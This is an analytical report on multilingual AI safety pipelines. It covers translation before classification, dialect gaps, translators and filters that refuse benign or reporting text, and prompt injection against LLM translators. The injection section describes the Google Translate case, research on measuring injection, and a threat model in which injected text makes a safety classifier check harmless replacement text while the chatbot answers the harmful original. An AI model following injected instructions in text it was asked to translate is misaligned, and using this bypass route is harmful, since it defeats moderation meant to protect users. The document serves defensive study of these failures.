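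Some of the lowest rates look wrong. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so romanizing it should change little beyond the accents. Yet Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 75% of ordinary Yoruba prompts but 0% of "romanized" ones. Ifebi and colleagues take such zeros as evidence that the effect depends on script, but a processing error seems at least as likely.

Even with these reservations, the results suggest that the safety filter and the chatbot's own refusals can fail together. If the language identifier mistakes a romanized prompt for English, the prompt skips translation and the English classifier may not flag it. The same romanization also makes a small chatbot less likely to refuse. Multiplying the two failure rates, as if they were independent, would therefore underestimate the risk. All three chatbots were small, so the study doesn't show how larger ones behave.

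### Untranslated text can also cause false alarms

A classifier that can't interpret a text may pass it or wrongly flag it. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports both kinds of error from the development of a classifier that works without a translator. In early tests, the classifier missed harmful prompts translated into other languages much more often than harmful prompts in English. It had learned to separate harmful from harmless text in English, but that ability didn't carry over to the other languages.

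An early attempt to fix this translated only the harmful training examples. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers solved the problem by including harmful and harmless examples in every language, in roughly equal numbers. But when translated harmless examples grew to about two-thirds of the data in one uncontrolled expansion, the classifier began to miss more harm in English.

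A pipeline with such a script-biased classifier would work well as long as every message reached the classifier in English. Suppose its false-alarm rate was 2% on English, and 1% of harmless Chinese messages reached it untranslated. If it flagged nearly all of those, the false-alarm rate for Chinese users would rise to almost 3%. Romanized messages would escape this bias because they use the same alphabet as English. The classifier could therefore flag a harmless Urdu greeting in Nastaliq and pass a threat in romanized Urdu.

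A recall test alone can't show how a classifier handles untranslated text. HaloGuard's early version flagged even harmless Chinese text about the weather, so it might have scored very well on harmful Chinese prompts. A useful test also needs harmless messages in the same language and script, including romanized messages, which HaloGuard's Hindi training data leaves out.

### Dialects under one label

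A single label such as "Arabic" can hide a lot of variation within a language. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write about 24,000 safe and unsafe prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and five dialects. Of the several classifiers they trained on these prompts, the best was based on MARBERTv2, a model already trained on about a billion Arabic tweets. The table gives its F1 for separating safe from unsafe prompts and for naming the type of harm.

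| Variety | Safe or unsafe | Type of harm | Prompts in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard | 0.96 | 0.91 | 11,619 |
| Syrian | 0.96 | 0.91 | 5,190 |
| Egyptian | 0.96 | 0.92 | 2,264 |
| Palestinian | 0.97 | 0.84 | 1,601 |
| Algerian | 0.95 | 0.80 | 984 |
| Moroccan | 0.85 | 0.69 | 2,393 |

The classifier misclassified 13% of Moroccan prompts and 2% of those in Modern Standard Arabic. The overall F1 of 0.95 doesn't show this gap because nearly half the prompts are in the standard language. Zaghouani and colleagues suggest that the classifier did badly on Moroccan because the dialect has a more distinct vocabulary and made up less of the training data. The shortage of training data is doubtful, at least for their own dataset, which has more Moroccan prompts than Egyptian or Algerian ones. Vocabulary is the better explanation, perhaps along with a shortage of Moroccan tweets in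 the model's earlier training.

None of these classifiers used translation, so the figures don't measure the effect of translating Moroccan Arabic into English first. But even a model trained on a lot of informal Arabic had trouble with the dialect. A translator trained mostly on formal text would probably have more trouble, and could make errors like the one that led to the 2017 arrest.

Identifying the dialect may help less than expected. When Zaghouani and colleagues gave the classifier each prompt's dialect, its F1 for safe and unsafe prompts stayed at 0.95, and its results on types of harm improved only slightly. A translator with separate settings for each dialect might benefit more, but only if the identifier returned something more specific than "Arabic".

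The chatbot behind the filter may respond safely to some of the harmful prompts that the filter misses. Zaghouani and colleagues also sent 500 of the harmful prompts to seven chatbots, most of them larger and newer than those in *Minionese*, and an automatic judge rated between 0.2% and 4.6% of the replies unsafe. The judge agreed with a human reviewer on only 78% of a sample, and the researchers believe the true rates are higher. These prompts were also in Arabic, a language with plenty of training data, and the result gives no reason to expect the same chatbots to do as well with romanized Moroccan.

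## Translators that refuse harmful text

Developers train general language models to refuse harmful requests, and this training can make an LLM translator refuse to translate harmful text. Given a Swahili threat to burn down a shop, the translator may return an English apology saying it can't help with violent content. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) call this a false refusal, because the request to translate was acceptable even though the text wasn't.

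Google and OpenAI also run filters separate from their models, which can stop a message before the model receives it or withhold a finished translation. The pipeline then gets an empty string or an error code instead of a written refusal. The safety check fails in much the same way as when the model refuses, but the remedies differ.

### Pass, block or escalate

When a translator refuses by returning an apology or an empty string, the classifier will probably label the apology safe, and it has nothing to flag in the empty string. If the pipeline acts on that label, the original message goes through. Messages that are more blatantly harmful are more likely to escape the check this way.

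A builder who detects the refusal can block the message or send it to a human reviewer. Suppose the translator in the earlier example refuses 8% of the thousand harmful messages and 0.1% of the million harmless ones (both rates are invented).

| Treatment of refusals | Harmful messages let through | Harmless messages blocked | Messages to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Block | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
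| Escalate | 0, if reviewers are right | 0, if reviewers are right | 1,080 |

Of the 1,080 refused messages, 7.4% are harmful, compared with 2.6% of the messages the classifier flagged in the earlier example. With these numbers, a refusal is a stronger warning sign than a flag, and a pipeline that passes refusals discards that information.

Blocking still hurts people who report or describe harm, because they use the same words as people who threaten it. Escalating to a reviewer avoids much of that damage, but the reviewer needs the original message and must be able to read its language, since the translator's apology contains almost no information about what the user wrote.

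### Which texts translators refuse

The strongest evidence that refusals concentrate on harmful text comes from a related task. Im and colleagues asked nine language models to rewrite hateful or offensive posts politely. The models refused about 3% to 32% of the posts, depending on the model and dataset, counting replies that did the task but added a lecture. The refused posts were generally more toxic than the average for their dataset, and a post's overall toxicity mattered more than swear words. The share of posts about nationality was 63% larger among the refusals than in the data, and the share about religion was 49% larger. The models refused less often in most of the other languages tested than in English, so these rates may overstate how often a translator working from those languages would refuse.

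*On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined how eight models translated English texts into eight languages for a public competition. Social media posts accounted for 68% of refusals and news for 3%. Some of that difference is unrelated to harm, because models also declined to translate web addresses, emojis and computer code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most sensitive to harmful or copyrighted content, while GPT-4 almost never refused.

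A model that rarely refuses to translate general text may refuse more often when the text is hateful. In the Urdu study, Kara-Isitt and colleagues recorded 29 translation refusals, 23 of them from GPT-4o. GPT-4o refused 0.5% of the posts it was given, even though the prompt asked for a faithful translation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B refused two each, and Qwen2.5-7B refused none.

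Llama's low refusal count may not carry over to other texts and prompts. For *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) used the same model to translate social media posts in English and French, and ran a script to identify refusals. They found that translation scores depended heavily on the instructions in the prompt, and refusal rates may too. A builder therefore has to measure refusals with the prompt and kind of message the pipeline will use.

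Whether a translator refuses a sentence can also depend on the target language. Kot, Koszowski and colleagues (2025), in *MultiSlav*, translated 997 sentences in all 20 directions between Czech, English, Polish, Slovak and Slovene. GPT-3.5 returned 109 empty outputs (0.55%) and Google's PaLM-2 returned 23 (0.12%). Kot and colleagues checked them all by hand and found that the sentences touched on subjects such as drugs, explosives, killing, sex or racial stereotypes. One English sentence about an apartment exploding as an official arrived was translated into Polish but triggered the filter when the target language was Czech. These were ordinary sentences from a translation benchmark, so a collection of real threats would probably produce more empty outputs.

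A refusal may also look like a translation, in which case a search for apologies would miss it. When Park and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the Korean posts about suicide, it returned text unrelated to the original for two of the posts it refused. One post was a request for help with suicide or self-harm, and the other was sexually explicit.

### Filters that block accounts of harm

Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, reports much higher rates for a historical text, the memoirs of Osman Agha, an Ottoman soldier who spent 11 years as a prisoner in Austria. Gemini 1.5 Pro left 208 of the 755 Ottoman Turkish sentences (about 27%) untranslated. A second attempt recovered 34 of them, which left 23% of the text missing. Results were similar for a German version, with 21% of sentences missing after one attempt and 19% after two, so the model's unfamiliarity with Ottoman Turkish was probably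 not the main cause.

Google's filter scored each sentence for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexually explicit content, and blocked the sentence if the scores were high enough. The memoirs describe war, captivity and sexual assault but don't promote them. In one blocked sentence, the narrator accuses a man of violating a young woman.

The filter could also misjudge text that the translator handled correctly. One sentence about a blacksmith's workshop used an Ottoman word that once meant a workplace but now means "brothel" in Turkish. The filter marked the sentence as sexually explicit, among other things. With the filter turned off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge". A company that adopts an LLM translator to avoid weak classifiers in other languages may therefore still depend on one inside the translation service.

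Turning off the adjustable filters did not unblock everything. One sexual passage that gave a girl's age as fifteen stayed blocked, as did a test sentence in modern Turkish in which a 15-year-old girl reported being sexually assaulted. In a pipeline that passes on empty translations, a report like that would reach the classifier as empty text, and the service would have no reason to offer help.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested commercial translators on public health and medical sentences in 36 languages. OpenAI's content filters wrongly withheld some translations by GPT-4o and by the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. A better translator would not fix this because, as Bansal and colleagues point out, the models had translated the sentences and the filter kept the results from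 the user.

### Evaluations that leave refusals out

Researchers often remove refusals before they calculate results. This is reasonable for measuring translation quality, but it misstates a safety pipeline's recall. Suppose a translator refuses 80 of 1,000 harmful test messages and the classifier flags 800 of the other 920. With the refusals removed, recall is 87% however the pipeline handles refusals. The pipeline's actual recall is 80% if it passes refused messages and 88% if it blocks them.

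Kara-Isitt and colleagues excluded all 29 refusals from their analysis. This has little effect on their results, since even GPT-4o's 23 refusals are few compared with the roughly 800 posts whose labels changed. But they were studying how harm gets lost between Urdu and English, and a refusal to translate a post is one of the clearest ways this happens.

Removing a modest share of the data can change which system looks best. Briakou and colleagues dropped every text for which any model had refused or added commentary, at most 13% of the texts in each language. Gemini 1.5 Pro was then in the top group in six of eight languages, up from two. Refusals explain only part of that change, much of which came from Gemini offering several translations. Bansal and colleagues were stricter, scoring each withheld translation as blank, which is closer to what a user or a classifier would receive.

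### Meta's comparison of 27 pipelines

*Translate, then Detect*, the Meta study from September 2025, is the most comprehensive test of both translation pipelines and refusals. It compared 27 pipelines in 17 languages, using ten datasets of posts that people had written and labelled. The translators were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, a fine-tuned Llama, Gemma 3 4B and NLLB-200. Eight ready-made classifiers and one language model judge classified the posts as toxic or not.

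The main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the AUC is the area beneath it:

AUC = ∫ recall d(false-alarm rate)

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

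This table shows the best AUC in ten of the languages. A "matched" classifier was trained on data from the same collection as the test posts.

| Language | Matched classifier | Unmatched classifier | Translation pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.88 | none | 0.99 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Italian | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
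| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | none | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Levantine Arabic | none | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Malayalam | none | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Translation beat unmatched classifiers in 13 of 16 languages. It beat matched classifiers in three of seven languages and tied them to two decimal places in two others, French and Italian. A company without labelled data in a language has a good reason to try translation, but one that has such data may gain little.

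The count of 13 wins for translation may be unreliable. In Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which share one dataset, every score was below 0.5, with or without translation. A score as low as 0.38 on more than 5,000 posts can't be due to chance. If someone reversed the labels by mistake, the true scores would be one minus the printed ones, and four of the 13 wins would become losses. Both Hebrew scores were also below 0.5. The overall conclusion still holds, because translation won in nine of the ten languages where the classifiers did better than guessing.

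The researchers also picked the best of many combinations of translator and classifier, which favours translation because it allowed more combinations. But when they used one multilingual classifier throughout, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

Translation tended to help most in languages with plenty of text on the web and good translation into English. It tended to help less in other languages, where builders have the fewest alternatives. Replacing the classifier with Llama 3.1 8B as a judge did not solve this problem. In six of the seven languages with the least data, the judge was less accurate than an ordinary English classifier working on Llama's translations.

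### Training a translator not to refuse

The Meta team noticed that Llama 3.1 8B was refusing to translate toxic posts, so they fine-tuned a copy on TowerBlocks, a collection of translation examples. They had both versions translate the same posts, then ran the translations through toxic-bert, an English classifier.

They counted refusals with Minos, a model that estimates the probability that a reply is a refusal. The refusal rate was the share of outputs that Minos scored above 0.95, a high threshold meant to avoid false positives. Fine-tuning lowered this rate in every language. Refusals were generally rarer in the languages with more data, and the rates differed so widely between languages that the paper plots them on three separate scales.

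People then checked a sample of the outputs that Minos had flagged, at least ten per dataset. All of the German and Thai outputs they checked were real refusals, but only 75% of the Malayalam, 70% of the Ukrainian and 40% of the Levantine Arabic ones were. (The paper's text describes the Ukrainian result as perfect, but its table gives 70%.) If Minos flagged 5% of all Levantine Arabic outputs, only about 2% of all outputs would be correctly flagged refusals. The true refusal rate could be higher, because nobody checked the outputs below the threshold. The paper doesn't say what caused the errors, but Minos may have flagged correct translations of posts in which someone declines to do something.

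The fine-tuned model translated every post in the checked sample. The paper concludes that fine-tuning can completely eliminate the original model's refusals, at least in the languages checked. The samples were too small to confirm this for any one language, because finding no refusals in ten posts is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 26%.

### Fewer refusals, but not always better detection

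Fine-tuning reduced refusals in all 17 languages but raised AUC in only 11, mostly those with plenty of data. It changed both how often the model refused and how well it translated, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. If the training examples included little Amharic or Kannada, for instance, the model may have become more willing to translate those languages without getting better at it.

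A refusal can also help a classifier rank posts correctly. Suppose a translator refuses 20% of toxic posts and no harmless ones. On average, each of the other toxic posts scores higher than 85% of the harmless posts. If a refused post scores higher than a share *x* of them, then:

AUC = 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × x

The result depends on what the classifier receives in place of the refused posts. The values of *x* here are invented.

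| Text that reaches the classifier | x | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A bland apology | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| A translation that has lost the harm | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| An apology that mentions hate speech | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| A good translation | 0.90 | 0.86 |

A translator's apology that mentions hate speech may score slightly higher than small talk. If fine-tuning replaces the apology with a translation that does not convey the harm, AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.78, even though the translator no longer refuses anything. If the translation is good, AUC rises to 0.86. This difference could explain why the gains were concentrated in languages that Llama already handled well, but the Meta team did not test that explanation.

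AUC can also understate the damage from refusals. If a translator replaces a harmful post with an apology that gets a harm score of 0.05, the apology still ranks above a harmless post with a score of 0.01. That raises AUC, but no practical threshold would flag either text. Recall at the threshold the company uses would reflect the missed post.

NLLB-200's results are another reason not to judge a translator by its refusals. The model was not trained to refuse, yet it was not part of the best translation pipeline in any of the 17 languages. GPT-4o was the best translator in nine, the original Llama in six and the fine-tuned Llama in two. Translation quality seems to have mattered more than willingness to translate, though five of the original Llama's six wins came from the dataset with scores below chance.

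### Catching refusals before the classifier

A pipeline can check for refusals before it scores the translation. Searching for common refusal phrases is easy but unreliable. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a study in which language models edited and drafted social media posts, found that another language model detected refusals better than keyword matching did. That model judged whether the output could itself be a social media post. An output counted as a refusal if it apologised to the user, cited a safety policy, or was empty or gibberish. Under this rule, a translated post that merely moralises should not be flagged. The rule would miss the unrelated text in the Korean study if that text could pass for a post, so a builder also needs a check that compares the translation with its source, such as quality estimation.

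Once the pipeline detects a refusal, it can send the message to a dedicated translation model. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for translating training data. A safety classifier first picked out the unsafe examples, about 5% of the total, and Google Cloud's conventional translator handled those. A pivot pipeline can't classify messages first, because it needs the translation to tell which ones are unsafe, but it can try the LLM translator first and switch if the LLM refuses.

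Dedicated translation models can soften slurs and coded language, so the fallback translation may be worse, and a low harm score on it should not cancel the warning from the refusal. A cautious builder would record the refusal and either lower the harm threshold for flagging that message or send it to a reviewer with the original text. If a provider's filter blocked the translation, the builder can also try turning the filter off, as Tekgürler did, but some blocks will remain.

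Tekgürler warns that the code around a translator can hide refusals if it skips to the next sentence after an error. In a long message, the classifier would then receive fluent English with the most serious sentence missing, and no apology or empty string to signal a problem. A program that translates sentence by sentence can easily detect this by comparing the number of sentences that went in with the number of translations that came out.

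## Google Translate and other translators that obey the text

An LLM translator can also follow instructions in the text instead of translating them. In February 2026, users found that Google Translate sometimes answered questions in the text it was supposed to translate. According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, Google had switched the service to its Gemini language models two months earlier.

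### What users found

The Tumblr user Argumate posted the first screenshots. The input combined a question in Chinese with an English instruction addressed to the translator, and the output included an answer to the question.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), describes an attempt to reproduce Argumate's tests on 7 February. All of them worked again except one about Google's founders, which the translator declined to answer. Injection also worked from Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French into English, the direction in which a pivot pipeline translates incoming messages, but not from English into other languages. When the instructions themselves were written in French, German or Japanese, the translator translated them instead of following them.

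Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* reported on 9 February 2026 that the problem occurred in the newer Advanced mode but not in Classic mode. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* added that it appeared mostly with languages such as Chinese and Japanese. Advanced mode is the Gemini option. Early in its rollout, Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations* described it as available to some iPhone users translating between English and French or Spanish.

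Haines, a security consultant, writes in *Google Translate PWNED* that Google first offered Advanced mode only in the United States and India, for English and about 20 other languages. Haines had no Advanced option and got a normal translation of a text containing an injected instruction. One failed injection is weak evidence that the older translator is immune, but it agrees with the press reports.

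Most of the published answers were trivial, such as the capital of France. However, The Decoder reports that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator got Google Translate to produce instructions for making drugs and malware. The evidence is screenshots on X, and The Decoder does not say whether the instructions would work. Android Central saw no real harm in the bug. The screenshots do show that the translator could write about subjects that a Gemini chatbot should refuse. With the Ottoman memoirs, by contrast, a Gemini filter blocked a prisoner's account of his own captivity, although that was a different Google product and an older model.

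Google had not commented when Android Authority and Android Central published their articles. The LessWrong poster considered reporting the problem to Google but did not, because the company excludes prompt injection from its rewards for AI bugs. Google does not appear to have announced a fix since, and no later public test seems to have settled whether the behaviour persists. Several people who tried it around 10 February got ordinary translations, possibly because Google had already changed something. But another user could still reproduce it on a desktop browser, though not with mobile settings, so Google may instead have been serving different translators to different people.

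### What the replication can and cannot show

The replication showed that a general language model was producing at least some of Google's translations. The best evidence is that the translator solved simple arithmetic, answered factual questions and, for one commenter, wrote a short story about two people in a park. A model trained only to translate would not have needed to learn these skills.

The translator's descriptions of itself are much weaker evidence. It described itself as a large language model trained by Google and, according to The Decoder, as Gemini 1.5 Pro, though the outlet calls the Gemini claim unreliable. Commenters got it to write that it was a teacher and to describe its hair with a blank for the colour. These look like sample answers rather than reports about the system. The same doubt applies to its claims to be conscious, which the post interprets as the model's default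 when it lacks a chatbot's training. The post's title refers to a "base model", one that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, but this model followed them.

One person ran the tests on one day, from one apparent location. The question about consciousness got an answer about half the time, but the post doesn't give the number of attempts, or any success rates for the other tests. According to the post, the instruction stopped working when it was reworded, yet the commenter got the short story with a modified version. A filter for one phrase would therefore have missed at least some variants.

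Most importantly for safety systems, the author did not test Google's translation API, the interface that other companies' software uses. A pivot pipeline would use the API rather than the consumer website, and the two may run different models.

### Why a translator follows its text

Translation was the original example of prompt injection. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), the post that named the attack, opens with a case in which Riley Goodside got OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a phrase of his choice instead of a French translation.

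An LLM translator receives the builder's instruction and the user's text as one sequence of tokens, including any markers between them. Training makes the model more likely to follow text in some positions than in others, but nothing in the model's design stops it from acting on a command in the user's text.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, measured this competition inside six open models with up to 32 billion parameters. A language model has many attention heads, components that draw information from earlier tokens. Just before the model starts its reply, each head divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens in the prompt. For each head, the researchers calculated:

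ρ = I / (I + D)

Here, I is the weight a head puts on the builder's instruction and D is the weight it puts on the user's text. The researchers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If a head puts 30% of its weight on the instruction, 50% on the text and 20% on the markers, ρ is 0.30/0.80, or 0.375.

In one head of Qwen3-8B, the ratio ρ was close to 1 for clean text and lower when the text contained an injected instruction. In another head, ρ tended to be lower when the model obeyed the instruction. A simple classifier that used these ratios separated clean from attacked inputs perfectly. Predicting whether the model would obey was harder, and translation was the hardest of the four tasks tested. The two predictions relied on largely different heads, so a model can detect an injected instruction without following it.

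An LLM used for translation can obey commands in the text because developers have trained it to follow instructions. Fine-tuning on translation teaches it to translate commands instead, but ordinary translation data probably contains few commands addressed to the translator, so the earlier habit can survive. The LessWrong post attributes the problem to understanding, since a model has to understand an instruction to translate it. That can't be the full explanation, because a dedicated translation model must also capture what a command means, and it translates the command.

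LLM translators sometimes do something other than translate, even when nobody is attacking them. *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (2025) found that QwQ, a model that reasons before answering, often explained the source sentence instead of translating it. A safety classifier would then score an explanation of the user's message, not a translation of it.

Some researchers now guard against injection in their own translation prompts. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) required its translator to treat the source strictly as plain text and follow no instructions inside it, which was sensible because the source texts were themselves instructions.

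Meanwhile, developers are training translators to accept more instructions. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes official categories in the 2026 edition of WMT, the main annual machine translation competition, for translations that must follow a glossary, a level of formality, a document structure or a style. A safety team could, for example, supply a glossary of local drug names. But the translator would then have to follow the team's glossary and ignore a similar request in the user's message, even though both arrive as text.

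### The first experiments, from March 2024

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested whether larger models resist injection better. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 English questions that test whether models answer truthfully. They translated the questions into German, French, Romanian and Russian. Each question had a clean version and an attacked version, which began with an instruction to answer the question instead of translating it.

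The tests covered six model families: T5, FLAN-T5, GPT-3, InstructGPT, Llama 2 and Llama 2-chat. The models ranged from 61 million to 175 billion parameters. All are now obsolete, so the results are useful mainly as history and for what they show about measurement.

BLEU, the standard score based on word overlap, detected the attack poorly. One reference translation was a question about which movies Australia still bans for being offensive. A good translation that used "films" and "offensiveness" scored 23. An output that instead answered the question, stating that Australia bans no movies for being offensive, scored 39. The answer reused a run of six words from the reference, which the good translation broke up with a synonym.

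Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore counted how many outputs ended with a question mark, which every correct translation should have and most answers should not. The table gives the average percentage of such outputs for two of the four languages.

| Direction | Clean | Attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 90.4 | 62.9 | 27.5 |
| French to English | 92.6 | 73.4 | 19.2 |
| English to German | 73.1 | 48.6 | 24.5 |
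| English to French | 73.9 | 54.5 | 19.4 |

Scores are much lower for English questions than for questions in other languages, but this is true even without an attack, and the attack lowers scores by about the same amount in both translation directions. These results give little support to the researchers' conclusion that models are more easily distracted by questions in English, the language they know best. The averages for the two directions also cover different models, because T5 and FLAN-T5 translated only from English.

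The question-mark test can count failed translations as successes. Without an example to follow, Llama 2 often copied the English question instead of translating it, and this passed the test. A mid-sized InstructGPT model dropped the injected instruction and garbled the question, but its output still ended with a question mark. In a safety pipeline, dropping the instruction is a problem because the English text no longer shows that anyone tried to manipulate the translator.

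Larger models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. On clean questions, performance mostly improved with size. Under attack, GPT-3 and InstructGPT translated from English into German and French best at a middling size, and the largest versions did much worse. Two later models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, the same size as the largest versions, reversed this decline. Llama 2 got worse with size when its prompt contained no sample translation, but a single example prevented most of this decline. Llama 2-chat got worse and then better as size increased. T5 and FLAN-T5 showed no clear pattern. Plausibly, larger models are better at following instructions in general, which helps the attacker until the models also get better at telling which instructions to follow.

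### The WMT 2024 test suite

The same researchers then tested working translation systems. In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) added questions containing prompt injections to the WMT 2024 competition in all its language pairs. One type of attack was a direct instruction to answer the question. Four others imitated the layout of a translation prompt, so that the system might treat part of the text as a new task.

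Besides counting question marks, they used GPT-4o mini to classify each output as a translation, an answer or something else. The table shows the percentage of outputs that failed each test on clean questions and under the direct attack.

| Type of system | No question mark, clean | No question mark, attacked | Judged an answer, clean | Judged an answer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General LLMs | 2 | 38 | 6 | 46 |
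| LLMs fine-tuned to translate | 2 | 5 | 6 | 26 |
| Commercial online translators | 0 | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| Other systems | 22 | 28 | 6 | 22 |

General LLMs, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B, did worst on both tests, even though their prompts contained four sample translations.

The two tests give very different results for fine-tuned LLMs. The judge labelled 26% of their outputs as answers, but only 5% lacked a question mark, so at least 21% ended with a question mark and still counted as answers. Some of these may have contained both a question and an answer, but the judge also labelled about 6% of outputs as answers when there was no attack, so many of the labels are probably mistakes. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the size of the remaining risk depends on which test is right.

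The attacks that imitated a prompt's layout changed the ranking. In the simplest of them, the judge marked 39% of the general LLMs' outputs as answers, compared with 32% of the online translators' and 31% of the fine-tuned LLMs'. Here too, 92% of the online translators' outputs ended with a question mark, so their 32% is probably too high. A translator that resists a direct command may still fail when the text looks like part of its own prompt. When the attack used JSON, a common data format, the judge found fewer answers, but BLEU scores fell further in most groups of systems.

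Systems that translated clean text better also tended to resist attacks better, but translation quality explained only about 14% of the variation in resistance between systems. Choosing the most accurate translator is therefore not a dependable way to get a resistant one.

The language of the attack had no consistent effect either. Miceli-Barone and Sun compared attacks in English with attacks in the source language for Czech-to-Ukrainian and Japanese-to-Chinese translation. When the direct command was in English rather than the source language, general LLMs answered 23 percentage points less often, while fine-tuned LLMs answered 16 points more often. Google Translate followed only English instructions in the February test, but a builder can't assume other translators will do the same.

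### Newer models and stronger prompts

Qin and colleagues have more recent figures, from August 2026. They attacked six open models on sentiment classification, summarization, reading comprehension and translation into Chinese. They injected instructions to output a fixed sentence instead of the task's real result. This is closer than question answering to what an attacker would want from a safety pipeline, because the attacker chooses the output.

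The researchers also compared six prompts of increasing strength. The weakest just stated the task. The strongest marked where the user's text began and ended, repeated the task afterwards and warned the model to ignore instructions in the text. For each prompt, they calculated a robustness score:

robustness = 1 − average predicted chance that the model obeys

The prediction comes from the attention ratios described above. Across all 144 combinations of model, task and prompt, the score had a rank correlation of −0.99 with the attacks' actual success rate, so it is a good guide to which combinations are most vulnerable.

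Translation was the least robust task. Its average score was 0.265 with the weakest prompt and 0.487 with the strongest, which correspond to predicted attack success rates of about 74% and 51%. The corresponding scores for reading comprehension were 0.622 and 0.831. Qin and colleagues suggest that a model asked to reproduce its input faithfully in another language is more likely to act on instructions in it. In reading comprehension, the model answers questions about the text, which may make the boundary between the task and the text clearer.

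A warning in the prompt therefore helps, but on these figures about half the attacks still work. Moving the task description into the separate channel for a developer's instructions often lowered the score, and marking the boundaries of the text did not help every model. Only the two strongest prompts brought consistent improvement.

The effect of size also depended on the prompt. Averaged over the four tasks, Qwen3-32B had the lowest score of the six models with the weakest prompt (0.206) and the highest with the strongest (0.837). The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B rose only from 0.420 to 0.516. This fits the mixed results from 2024. A large model follows instructions well, including the attacker's, and a clear prompt gives it better instructions to follow. A builder who upgrades to a larger translator but keeps a one-line prompt could make the pipeline easier to attack.

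None of these models had been fine-tuned to translate, and all were much weaker than the strongest commercial models of late 2026. The figures are best read as a warning about cheap open models that a company might use to translate millions of messages.

### What dedicated models avoid

Sun and Miceli-Barone prepared their test questions with mBART-50, a dedicated translation model, because such models don't take instructions. The model had no tendency to answer the questions, but the researchers still had to check its output and remove bad and incomplete translations by hand.

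X-Guard's retrained mBART-50 should also resist injected commands, but its ordinary translation errors were already a serious problem without an attacker. The "other systems" group in the WMT 2024 suite, which includes several conventional translation models, shows a similar pattern. On clean text, 22% of its outputs already lacked a question mark, and the direct attack raised that share by only six points. The comparison is rough because the group also includes systems whose design is unknown.

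An LLM was the best translator in every language in Meta's comparison, so a builder who chose by detection scores alone would pick a translator that can follow instructions in the text it translates.

A dedicated translation model also protects only the translation step. If it translates an injected command accurately, the next step receives that command in good English. This does no special harm to a conventional classifier, which only assigns a score. But in a translate-then-judge pipeline, the judge is a general LLM that may follow the command, so its prompt needs the same protection as an LLM translator's.

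### When the checker and the chatbot work from different texts

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated this attack on the translator inside a deployed safety pipeline. Some steps in the case for taking it seriously have been demonstrated, and others are inferred.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A widely used translator follows instructions in the user's text | Shown in Google Translate, February 2026 |
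| The text's author can choose the sentence that replaces the translation | Measured in six open models |
| The safety classifier passes the harmless replacement | Inferred from how a pivot pipeline works |
| The chatbot answers the harmful original | Inferred, and depends on the chatbot's own refusals |

When the classifier checks a translation but the chatbot receives the original message, an instruction injected into the message gives the user some control over the classifier's input without changing the chatbot's input. If the translator replaces a harmful request with small talk, the classifier checks only the small talk, and the original request reaches the chatbot.

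A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the pipeline normally catches 76% of harmful messages, as in the example near the beginning, and flags 2% of harmless text. If injection succeeds 51% of the time, as the translation score with the strongest prompt predicts, recall for messages that contain an injection is:

0.49 × 0.76 + 0.51 × 0.02 = 0.38

At the 74% success rate predicted for the weakest prompt, recall would be about 21%. These figures apply only to people who attack the translator, who may be a tiny share of users. But attackers can try again, and with recall at 38%, three independent attempts would give a 94% chance that at least one message got through. Real attempts would not be fully independent, and a service that counted blocked messages could suspend the account before one got through.

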